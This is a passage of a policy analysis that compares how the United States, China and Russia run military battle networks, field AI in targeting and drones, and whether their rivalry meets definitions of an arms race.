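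Much of the Russian network also runs on services that Russia does not control. Soldiers have used Discord, an American chat service, to share live drone video, and some complained when the Russian government blocked it in October 2024. The American company SpaceX did not sell terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Russia, but Russian soldiers obtained them through intermediaries. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began allowing only registered terminals to work in Ukraine. Russian units lost connections along parts of the front, and Ukrainian troops soon regained some ground in the south, though it is hard to tell how much the outage contributed.

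A company caused this failure by changing its list of customers, without any jamming or missile strike. Commercial links helped Russian units adapt faster than the defence ministry could have equipped them, but a network that an American company can switch off would not last long in a war against the United States.

Ukraine has the same weakness, though the country it depends on is usually friendly. When Washington restricted Ukraine's access to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, Ukrainian targeting suffered immediately, according to *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026).

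### The American network and its delays

The United States has its own plan to connect its forces, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" means that allies take part, "joint" that all the armed services do, and "all-domain" that the network covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In principle, any suitable sensor could pass target data to any suitable weapon.

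Parts of such a network were working by 2016, when an American F-35 fighter detected a target drone in a test and passed its position to a navy missile, which destroyed the drone where the navy's own radar could not detect it. Welch and colleagues found that Chinese authors study both CJADC2 and the navy programme behind such tests.

Connecting the rest has been slow, partly because the armed services bought their radios and software separately over decades. The F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters, for example, come from the same company, but the hard-to-detect data link that F-22s use among themselves does not work with the one that F-35s use. The Air Force, Army and Navy then each started their own programme to fix such problems.

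In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced that a first usable version of CJADC2 was ready. But in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which investments the project needed or measuring its progress. It also found that rules on classified information made it hard to share data, especially with allies. No auditor publishes the PLA's faults, but its engineers complain about many of the same problems.

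American forces have also used their network in combat in Venezuela and Iran in 2026, but neither opponent could do much to American satellites or data links. Jones and colleagues point out that every military, including the American one, would struggle in a war against another major power. Ma adds that American aircraft and ships are ageing and their replacements are late.

Near Taiwan, tracking moving ships would also be a different problem for each side. The PLA would have to find a few American ships in a very large ocean, while the Americans would know roughly where the invasion fleet was, because it has to cross a strait about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. At 15 knots, the fleet could cross there in under five hours. The American network would therefore have less searching to do but very little time to distribute targets, and Chinese missiles would be hitting the bases it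 relies on.

### What works, and how far from home

China probably has a working network for striking fixed targets out to about Guam. It can hit a runway without a recent sighting, much of its communication runs through cables, and it has had years to plan. It would waste missiles because it is slow to assess damage, but it has many of them. Work's claim of near parity holds for fixed targets within this range.

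Within a few hundred miles of China's coast, the PLA's radars, aircraft, ships and satellites overlap, and it could probably find and hit some moving American ships in the first hours of a war. Its chances would fall as the Americans attacked those sensors and as events departed from the plan. Between the first and second island chains, it would depend much more on satellites, and success against a manoeuvring carrier group is quite uncertain. Beyond the second chain, there is little reason to expect the network to work well. Wuthnow also expects many PLA capabilities to decline significantly with distance from the mainland.

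Russia has a fast and dangerous network near the front in Ukraine, extending in places to 100 km or more behind it. Deeper than that, it can hit power stations and other fixed targets but seldom anything that moves. Russia did not have a working theatre-wide network in 2022, although Work had judged in 2016 that it nearly did. Since then it has mostly built a shorter-range network with borrowed parts, some of which it would probably have to do without in a war against NATO.

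Only the United States has shown that it can run a theatre-wide network on the far side of an ocean. It has not shown that it can do so near China, where its network would have to work under heavier attack than any it has yet faced.

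## How far each military has put AI to use

All three militaries say they are adding AI to their networks and weapons, but their announcements range from software that helped choose targets in a war to notices inviting bids for such software. This section therefore classes a system as fielded if ordinary units use it in operations, on trial if a military is testing it or has ordered it but is still waiting for most deliveries, and requested or planned if the only evidence is a tender, memo or speech. China is secretive, so a lack of evidence that the PLA has fielded a system is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

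### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work set up in April 2017 to pick out people and vehicles in drone video.

Maven speeds up the early steps of the kill chain. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in pictures from satellites and drones. The system compares them with radar tracks and intelligence reports and puts everything on one map. An officer can open a marked object, check the evidence and forward the object as a proposed target, and the software suggests a weapon for it. A commander decides whether to strike, so Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. In the Iran war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude to help analyze the information it had collected, according to The Washington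 Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving air force officer.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article citing Reuters. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said that warnings about Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers nearly 190 nautical miles in 25 minutes, so many of the old warnings must have concerned places the crew had already passed.

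Both men were praising their own forces' tools, but their accounts are plausible. The strike totals are harder to interpret because American planners had studied Iran for decades and presumably had much of the first day's target list ready before the war. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff would have found without the software.

Finding targets quickly did not win the war. By July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

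The worst known failure came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials confirmed to several news organisations that their forces were involved, and reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so Maven's part in the error is unclear. Outdated data can lead to deaths without any AI, but approving more targets creates more chances for error. If 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, a staff that approves 34 a day will make about one mistake every three days, while a staff that approves 340 will make more than three a day. To keep mistakes from increasing, faster software has to be more accurate or people have to check its proposals more carefully.

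Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on civilian casualties, thinks the most important check is to assess the results after a strike, because a military that does not do this cannot tell whether its tools help. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. An investigation of the first American experiments with AI targeting, in Somalia, found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Harm rose after the US introduced AI, although that alone does not prove AI was the cause.

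### Commercial models on classified networks

American forces were using Claude in Iran while the Pentagon was removing it. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk when the talks failed, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The two sides were still in court over the designation in September.

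On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to run their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all of Maven's. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, though he was in charge of the change and had an interest in reporting that it went well. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it.

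The public knows little about what the new models do beyond Maven. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained in its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used these tools. A lawsuit revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

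Far more people use GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. In its first five months, more than 1.3 million people tried it and sent tens of millions of prompts, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. If they sent 50 million, that averages fewer than 40 prompts per person. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

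The department also counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Yet one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, and that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. Perhaps some offices have better access than others, or the department defines agents broadly. GenAI.mil is in use, but mostly for paperwork and not very intensively.

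### From Replicator to a drone command

The American record is weaker in drones. In August 2023 Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that a programme called Replicator would field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports.

Its best-known successor, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small one-way attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. That is well below the 300,000 that Ferguson compared with Chinese production. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones, and Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance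 Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that the companies were struggling to get parts. After the second, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more, bringing the total ordered or planned to less than half of the goal.

The drones improved quickly. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet managed to fly 10 km, but all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 km. The officials who announced these results gave no figures for autonomy or for performance under jamming, which would better indicate how the drones would perform in a war with China.

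American forces in the Middle East have received equipment in larger numbers, most of it defensive. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) repeats a Pentagon announcement that more than 25,000 systems were delivered in a year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones. About 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines.

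*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created one office in July 2026 to manage uncrewed weapons and the defences against them. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Under a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), the Pentagon must choose a commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027. Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. The memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one.

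### What the PLA has asked for and bought

Nothing comparable to the Maven record exists for China. The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Bresnick works, have examined these notices in two studies covering 2023 and 2024.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied which organisations win the contracts. They used keywords and a language model to identify 2,857 award notices related to AI, which named 1,560 winning organisations. They then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

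State-owned firms and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still lead, making up 11 of the 15 biggest contract winners. CETC, a state electronics group that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Newer suppliers are catching up in the number of contracts they win, but not in their value. Of the 338 organisations, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state firms. State firms took about 63 per cent of the money that went to the 338, counting only contracts whose notices gave prices.

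"No state ownership" means only that a company's website does not mention any. The most successful of these companies, iFlytek Digital, has close links to iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm that has helped the government with surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

The PLA's published contract spending was small. The 2,090 award notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. By comparison, the Pentagon spent roughly $782 million on the drones and drone defences it sent to the Middle East in 2026 alone. The Chinese total leaves out secret contracts, which probably cover the expensive weapons. The PLA also bought more over time, publishing a fifth more award notices in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023.

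The other study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines what the PLA wanted. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, documents that describe a product and invite companies to bid. A language model translated them, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, sensing, cyber and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later studies. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

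The requests match the PLA's known weaknesses. Many were for ways to find submarines, such as training software to recognise them in sonar recordings or mapping the ocean's ordinary noise so that unusual sounds stand out. Others were for decision-support systems, which the PLA hopes will make up for weak judgement among its officers. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. Only a few were for assessing damage afterwards, which is surprising because the Department of War expects the PLA to be slow to decide whether to strike again.

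Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. Most projects had small budgets, and many had to finish within three to six months, which suggests that PLA units were experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

More recent notices mention specific AI models. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another wanted to use DeepSeek in a system for commanding a group of uncrewed vehicles.

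### What a tender can and cannot prove

A tender proves that some part of the PLA wanted a product at a certain date and thought a company might be able to supply it. An award notice proves that the PLA chose a supplier, sometimes at a known price. Neither proves that the supplier delivered the product, that it worked, or that any unit uses it. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the two collections do not match up and the PLA does not publish every award.

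Public tenders also give a slanted picture. The PLA publishes them largely to reach companies that have not worked for it before, so they probably exaggerate the importance of private firms. They also reflect what the PLA lacks more than what it has. Hundreds of pages about detecting submarines show ambition, but the PLA would have less reason to write them if it could already find American submarines reliably.

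The two studies show widespread experimentation but do not establish how much of it has reached ordinary units. Probasco and colleagues write that they cannot tell how far the PLA is successfully adopting the technology.

### Drones on parade

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War, the PLA showed stealthy attack drones, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots that the Chinese press calls wolves. Officials had said beforehand that all the equipment on display was in active service.

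China's parade through Tiananmen Square is better evidence than a procurement tender that its drones exist, but most were carried on trucks, which revealed nothing about their software. Some may be in service only with a test unit. An exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026 is more informative because uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted other vessels as a group. Ruzic (2026) writes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the boats divided decisions among themselves. It was probably a good trial, but it was only a trial, because nobody was jamming or shooting at the boats.

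### Russia's drones and borrowed chips

Russia has used AI against a capable enemy for longer than the United States or China has, though mostly in limited ways. The best-known example is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area until its operator picks a target, then dives into it). Open-source researchers had counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, according to Ruzic. Some Lancets carried smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers made for robots, to help them recognise and follow targets. A newer version of the reconnaissance drone that works with the Lancet can detect, identify and track targets automatically.

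Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit. This is probably too high, since it comes from the side that fires them, and outside counts rely heavily on videos that Russians choose to publish. But the Lancet would make economic sense even at a much lower rate. Each one costs $35,000, so a hit costs about $45,000 at the claimed rate. If only a quarter hit, it costs $140,000, which is still cheap for a gun or radar worth several million.

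The Lancet's operator normally chooses the target, but Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a cheaper attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U could navigate without satellites and search for and select targets by itself, using a Jetson module on a Chinese-made computer. If so, Russia has used an autonomous weapon in combat. Ukraine examined captured drones, so its description of the parts is credible, but it is much harder to tell from a wreck how often the software chooses a target without a pilot.

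These drones do not require a strong national AI industry. A program that recognises vehicles is small, anyone can download a basic version for free, and a few ordinary graphics cards can train it on pictures from the front. Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which Russia does not have. Its best-known models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, and none is close to the leading American or Chinese models. Around the end of 2024, Putin told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Russia can run downloaded Chinese models, but doing so would make it depend on China for its software as well as for much of its drone hardware.

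Ruzic argues that shortages have helped Russia by forcing engineers to make weapons that are cheap and quick to change. The manufacturer can respond to a complaint from the front within weeks, whereas an American programme typically takes five to ten years from concept to deployment. The argument has some merit, but Ukraine adapts at least as quickly with much more foreign help, so the pressure of the war probably explains more than the shortages do. Russia's lack of chips has also not helped it with the kind of large-scale data analysis that Maven does.

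### What holds each of them back

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in December 2025 it made it possible for Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 there under licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA would not rely on American chips and does not need them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cannot be sold to China under the rules, to run Chinese models for research on radar and infrared signatures.

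Huang is wrong if he means that the PLA does not want the chips. But sixteen H100s fit into two servers, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined buyer from getting two. The controls have a better chance of slowing companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which need thousands of chips and whose models the PLA uses. That is the strongest argument for keeping the controls, although distillation and better Chinese chips both weaken it. Jetson modules are even harder to control, because shops and distributors worldwide sell them to hobbyists and factories.

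The United States has the chips but struggles to get enough drone parts from outside China. A military cannot fix this shortage by spending money as quickly as it can sign an agreement with a software company.

The combat data each country has depends on its recent wars. Russia has years of video from a front with heavy jamming and camouflage, though this would be little help in finding ships. American forces have data from a large air campaign against weak air defences. China has hardly any combat data, as its own specialists complain.

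The Pentagon has chosen to take more risk on testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees weapons testing by about half, and the separate office for responsible AI is short of staff. One argument for hurrying comes from an article in the PLA's newspaper, where Wang Ronghui describes "dissipative warfare". This would wear an enemy down by creating confusion faster than its procedures can sort it out, and Ruzic reads it as a plan to exploit Western rules on human review. But a newspaper article is not doctrine, and a side that floods its opponent with false information would presumably benefit if the opponent stopped checking it. Russia tests on the battlefield, where it learns quickly but its own soldiers suffer when systems fail.

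Russia's most serious weakness is a shortage of talent. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. China has plenty of engineers but doubts its officers' judgment. Software may not solve this problem, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will also find it hard to judge a computer's advice about it. The American military can call on the best AI companies in the world, but its staff cannot always use those companies' best products.

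The United States has an obvious difficulty in its relations with those companies. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and no Chinese company could safely refuse the PLA's in public. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model in Maven within months, which suggests that one company's refusal does little to hinder the military while several others are willing to supply it. New Chinese companies face a different obstacle, because many tenders require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. The PLA evidently makes exceptions, since DeepSeek was founded only in 2023.

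| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fielded** | Maven, in a major air campaign; AI models for office work; some one-way attack drones | Many drones, but with little public evidence of how much AI they use | Drones that track targets by machine vision; possibly some that choose their own |
| **On trial or on order** | Tens of thousands of small attack drones; newer models for classified work | Uncrewed boats that work in groups; many small software projects | Frequent upgrades, tested in combat |
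| **Requested or planned** | Autonomous Warfare Command; more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 | Submarine detection, decision support, control of large drone groups | AI at every level of decision-making |
| **Main limits** | Drone parts, weak testing, disputes with suppliers | Combat data, advanced chips, officers' judgement | Chips, skilled people, dependence on China |

### Models, factories and combat experience

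The American lead in AI models matters most where a military has more information than its people can read. Maven is the only system from the three countries publicly known to have processed such information across a whole theatre during a war. A lead of several months in language models helps with this work, but experience of fitting a model into a working system and getting officers to use it probably matters more, and the PLA cannot gain that experience by training its models on the answers of American ones.

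A lead in AI matters much less in small drones. Target-tracking software is cheap and widely available, so the side with more drones has the advantage unless the other side's are far more accurate. If 1,000 American drones hit 60 per cent of the time and 5,000 Chinese drones hit 20 per cent of the time, the Americans would get 600 hits and the Chinese 1,000. To draw level, the United States would need about 670 more drones or a hit rate of 100 per cent. Both countries can copy software improvements within weeks, but neither can build a factory and its suppliers in that time.

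China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and its factories could switch to making military ones. This would help the PLA less on the first day of a war over Taiwan than later, since most small drones cannot fly across the strait and would have to travel by ship. If the war lasted for months, China's manufacturing would probably outweigh the American lead in AI models. The American lead would matter more if the outcome depended on finding and sinking an invasion fleet in the first few days, provided that enough missiles were already in place to hit the ships the software found.

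Outside a land war near its own border, Russia's combat experience does not outweigh the advantage of either the United States or China. It is also the easiest of the three advantages for others to acquire. The United States gets some of the same experience through Ukraine, where drones financed by Eric Schmidt had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with AI guidance by the spring of 2025, according to Ruzic. China can learn from Russia, which depends on Chinese parts and so is in a poor position to refuse.

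## Whether the competition is an arms race

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that the world might start a "global AI arms race". Three years later Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, said there might be such a race but that the United States had not yet joined it. The Chinese government now blames Washington for an arms race and denies that China ever takes part in one. People use the term for almost any rivalry they dislike, so it needs a definition before anyone can say who is right.

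### Three tests

The political scientist Colin Gray offered a widely used definition in 1971. In an arms race, two or more parties see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and shape their forces with an eye to what the others have done and may do next. That gives three tests:

1. **Rivals.** Each state has particular opponents in mind.
2. **Speed.** The states build up their forces unusually fast.
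3. **Reaction.** Each builds partly because the other does.

Gray did not specify what pace counts as unusual, but Michael Wallace did in a 1979 article that Paul Scharre uses in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Wallace found that military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 to 25, during arms races. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent annual growth and in about seven at 10 per cent. For Wallace, an arms race also required that the rivals have roughly comparable capabilities and that the growth come from their rivalry rather than domestic politics.

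Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, distinguishes whether states are racing from whether they should be. A state may pass all three tests and still be right to arm if its opponent would otherwise attack. It makes a mistake only if it arms more than its situation justifies, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) used this idea to warn policy makers about the many new "races" they were hearing of, in AI, cyber operations and hypersonic weapons, while accepting that the threats from China and Russia were real.

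### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned the idea of reaction into mathematics. Let *x* be one state's arms and *y* its rival's. The first state's arms change each year at the rate

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

and the rival's follow the same rule with *x* and *y* swapped. The number *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms. The number *a* measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is its grievance, which makes it arm even against a rival that has no weapons.

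If the two states are identical and start with equal arms, *x* and *y* stay equal, so the rate becomes (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*. With grievance (*g*) at 1, cost (*a*) at 0.8 and reaction (*k*) at 0.5, the rate is 1 − 0.3*x*. It falls to zero when *x* reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the build-up stops there. If the reaction is 0.9 instead, the rate is 1 + 0.1*x*, which is always positive and keeps rising, so arms grow without limit.

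| Years after starting from zero | Arms with a reaction of 0.5 | Arms with a reaction of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 64 |

The two cases look much alike after one year, so a few years of budgets may not be enough to tell which kind of competition is under way. States that did not react to each other would also arm, up to a level of 1.25, because of their grievance. A build-up on both sides therefore does not prove that the states are reacting to each other.

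One state that reacts strongly to its rival cannot produce a runaway race alone. If one side's reaction number is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5, their arms settle at about 8.9 and 6.8. Arms grow without limit only if the product of the two reaction numbers exceeds the product of the two cost numbers, which is 0.64 here.

Nobody can measure the numbers in Richardson's arms race model well. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model also treats arms as a single quantity, although China answered American aircraft carriers mostly with missiles. Its practical use is to direct attention to whether one side's spending speeds up when the other's does.

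### Total budgets

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes estimates that allow for some of what governments leave out of their official budgets. These are its figures for 2024:

| | Military spending | Growth over 2023, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $997 billion | 5.7% |
| China | $314 billion | 7.0% |
| Russia | $149 billion | 38% |

Only Russia, which was fighting a war, was above Wallace's 10 per cent threshold. The United States and China were a little above the normal rate.

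In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That is 44 per cent more than the $1.01 trillion enacted for the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress approved the full request, American military spending would grow at several times Wallace's threshold.

But $350 billion of the request is so-called mandatory money, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The administration wanted Congress to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Without that money, the request falls to $1.1 trillion, and the increase is about 9 per cent before inflation, just under the threshold. In October Pete Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio's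 *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). He called it a one-time investment, and a single large increase would be weaker evidence of a race than several in a row.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives another reason for caution. The committee recommended what it called the largest annual defence budget in American history, excluding one-off money, but this was only 3.22 per cent of the economy, well below the Cold War average. A country can build up quickly from that level without straining itself, so in Richardson's terms, the cost of arms is not yet holding the United States back much.

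### Spending on AI and autonomy

The American figures for AI and autonomy have risen much faster than the total, but each one counts different things.

| Fiscal year | AI and autonomy | Share of the total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $5 billion | 0.7% | AI-related research and development |
| 2026 (request) | $13.4 billion | 1.3% | AI and autonomy, mostly uncrewed vehicles |
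| 2027 (request) | $74.2 billion | 5.1% | Drones, defences against them and related supply |

The 2020 figure is an outside estimate that Scharre cites. The 2026 figure comes from the Pentagon's first separate budget line for AI and autonomy, which included $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The table's 2027 figure is the sum of $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, both from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Human pilots control many of these vehicles, so none of the figures measures how much the Pentagon spends on AI itself.

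The $53.6 billion is also meant to last several years. By Oliverio's breakdown, it includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. If those are left out and the remaining $25.7 billion is spread evenly over five years, the first-year total is about $26 billion, still nearly double the 2026 request. That total includes the other $20.6 billion, which also pays for some drone defences. The increase is abnormal by any reasonable count, provided Congress funds it. The budget of one small Pentagon office for autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

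China publishes no comparable figure. Wuthnow describes its defence budgets as growing at "high single-digit rates". The PLA's published AI contracts leave out secret work, so they cannot show how much China spends on military AI or how fast that spending is growing.

Counting equipment can help a little, because it can reveal buildups that don't show up in total spending. A government can build up one kind of equipment very quickly on a slowly growing budget if prices fall or if it spends less on something else. China had more than three times as many surveillance satellites, an essential part of a battle network, in January 2024 as in 2018. That implies growth of about 20 per cent a year, which is as fast as in an arms race.

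### Looking for reactions

The United States and China plainly have each other in mind. Kathleen Hicks presented Replicator as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Senate committee listed China first among the adversaries it cited in support of its 2027 recommendation, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. These statements are direct evidence that the United States is reacting to China, though officials seeking money also have a reason to mention China.

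Chinese officers watched the Third Offset Strategy closely. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, documents their interest. They also watched commercial AI. One article that Scharre cites on Chinese ideas of machine-speed warfare appeared on a PLA website on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. Its author, Chen Hanghui of an army command college, wrote that AI would change the rules of the game. Because the strategy and the match came so close together, nobody can say how much of the PLA's interest in AI came from each.

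China's total military budget shows little sign of a reaction to the Third Offset. Beijing announced increases of 12.2 per cent for 2014 and 10.1 per cent for 2015, then of between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent each year from 2016 to 2025. Spending grew more slowly after the Third Offset than before, probably because the Chinese economy was slowing down. The government may have moved money towards AI within the total, and outsiders could not have seen this. But if China reacted strongly to American military policy in general, the budget's growth rate should have varied more.

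The American drone surge has causes besides China. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). His description fits the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East better than anything the PLA has done. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars speed up competition between great powers by testing new weapons and showing everyone what works. A state that buys drones after seeing them work in Ukraine might have bought them even if its main rival had done nothing.

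Some motives are domestic, and Wallace's definition excludes these. In its budget overview, the Department of War promises that its investments in new capabilities will create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Its page on drones mentions "adversary unmanned systems" without naming a country. In the department's press release, Hegseth blamed earlier administrations for underinvesting "while our enemies grew stronger", but he did not name those enemies.

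It is harder to find a Chinese demonstration that led directly to an American AI programme. The best-known reaction to a Chinese demonstration concerned hypersonic weapons rather than AI. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared a Chinese test to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, but the United States was already developing hypersonic weapons.

### The case against the term

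Heather Roff, an American researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons, wrote in 2019 that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". The usual objection to the term is that AI is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. The same software can tag holiday photographs or pick out vehicles in drone video. Because civilian companies do most of the work, Horowitz thought military uses might spread quickly and give the first country to adopt them only a short lead, which would leave less to gain from hurrying. He also allowed for the opposite case, in which the most important military uses come from secret research that rivals cannot easily copy.

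In *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz wrote that an AI arms race "is coming", but that there would be many such races among many countries rather than a single one between the United States and China.

The comparison with electricity is still sound in 2026, and open models have spread as fast as Horowitz thought they might. But the comparison does not rule out an arms race. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, even though civilian ships also used steam turbines like those in HMS *Dreadnought*. In the same way, two countries can race to build autonomous drones even though AI also has many peaceful uses.

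The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects that the metaphor treats a source of economic growth as a contest that one side must lose. This is a good reason not to call the whole AI industry an arms race, but it has little relevance to weapons. Lawfare adds that the word "race" makes most readers imagine a finish line. Neither Gray's definition nor the naval race before 1914 required one.

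Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions for an arms race, but he objected that spending 0.7 per cent of a budget was far too little to count as one. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1 per cent, and that the real competition was over who could best adopt the technology. Six months later the Pentagon requested so much money that the old percentage is now a poor guide. His point about adoption has held up better, since an army that buys drones must still learn how to use them.

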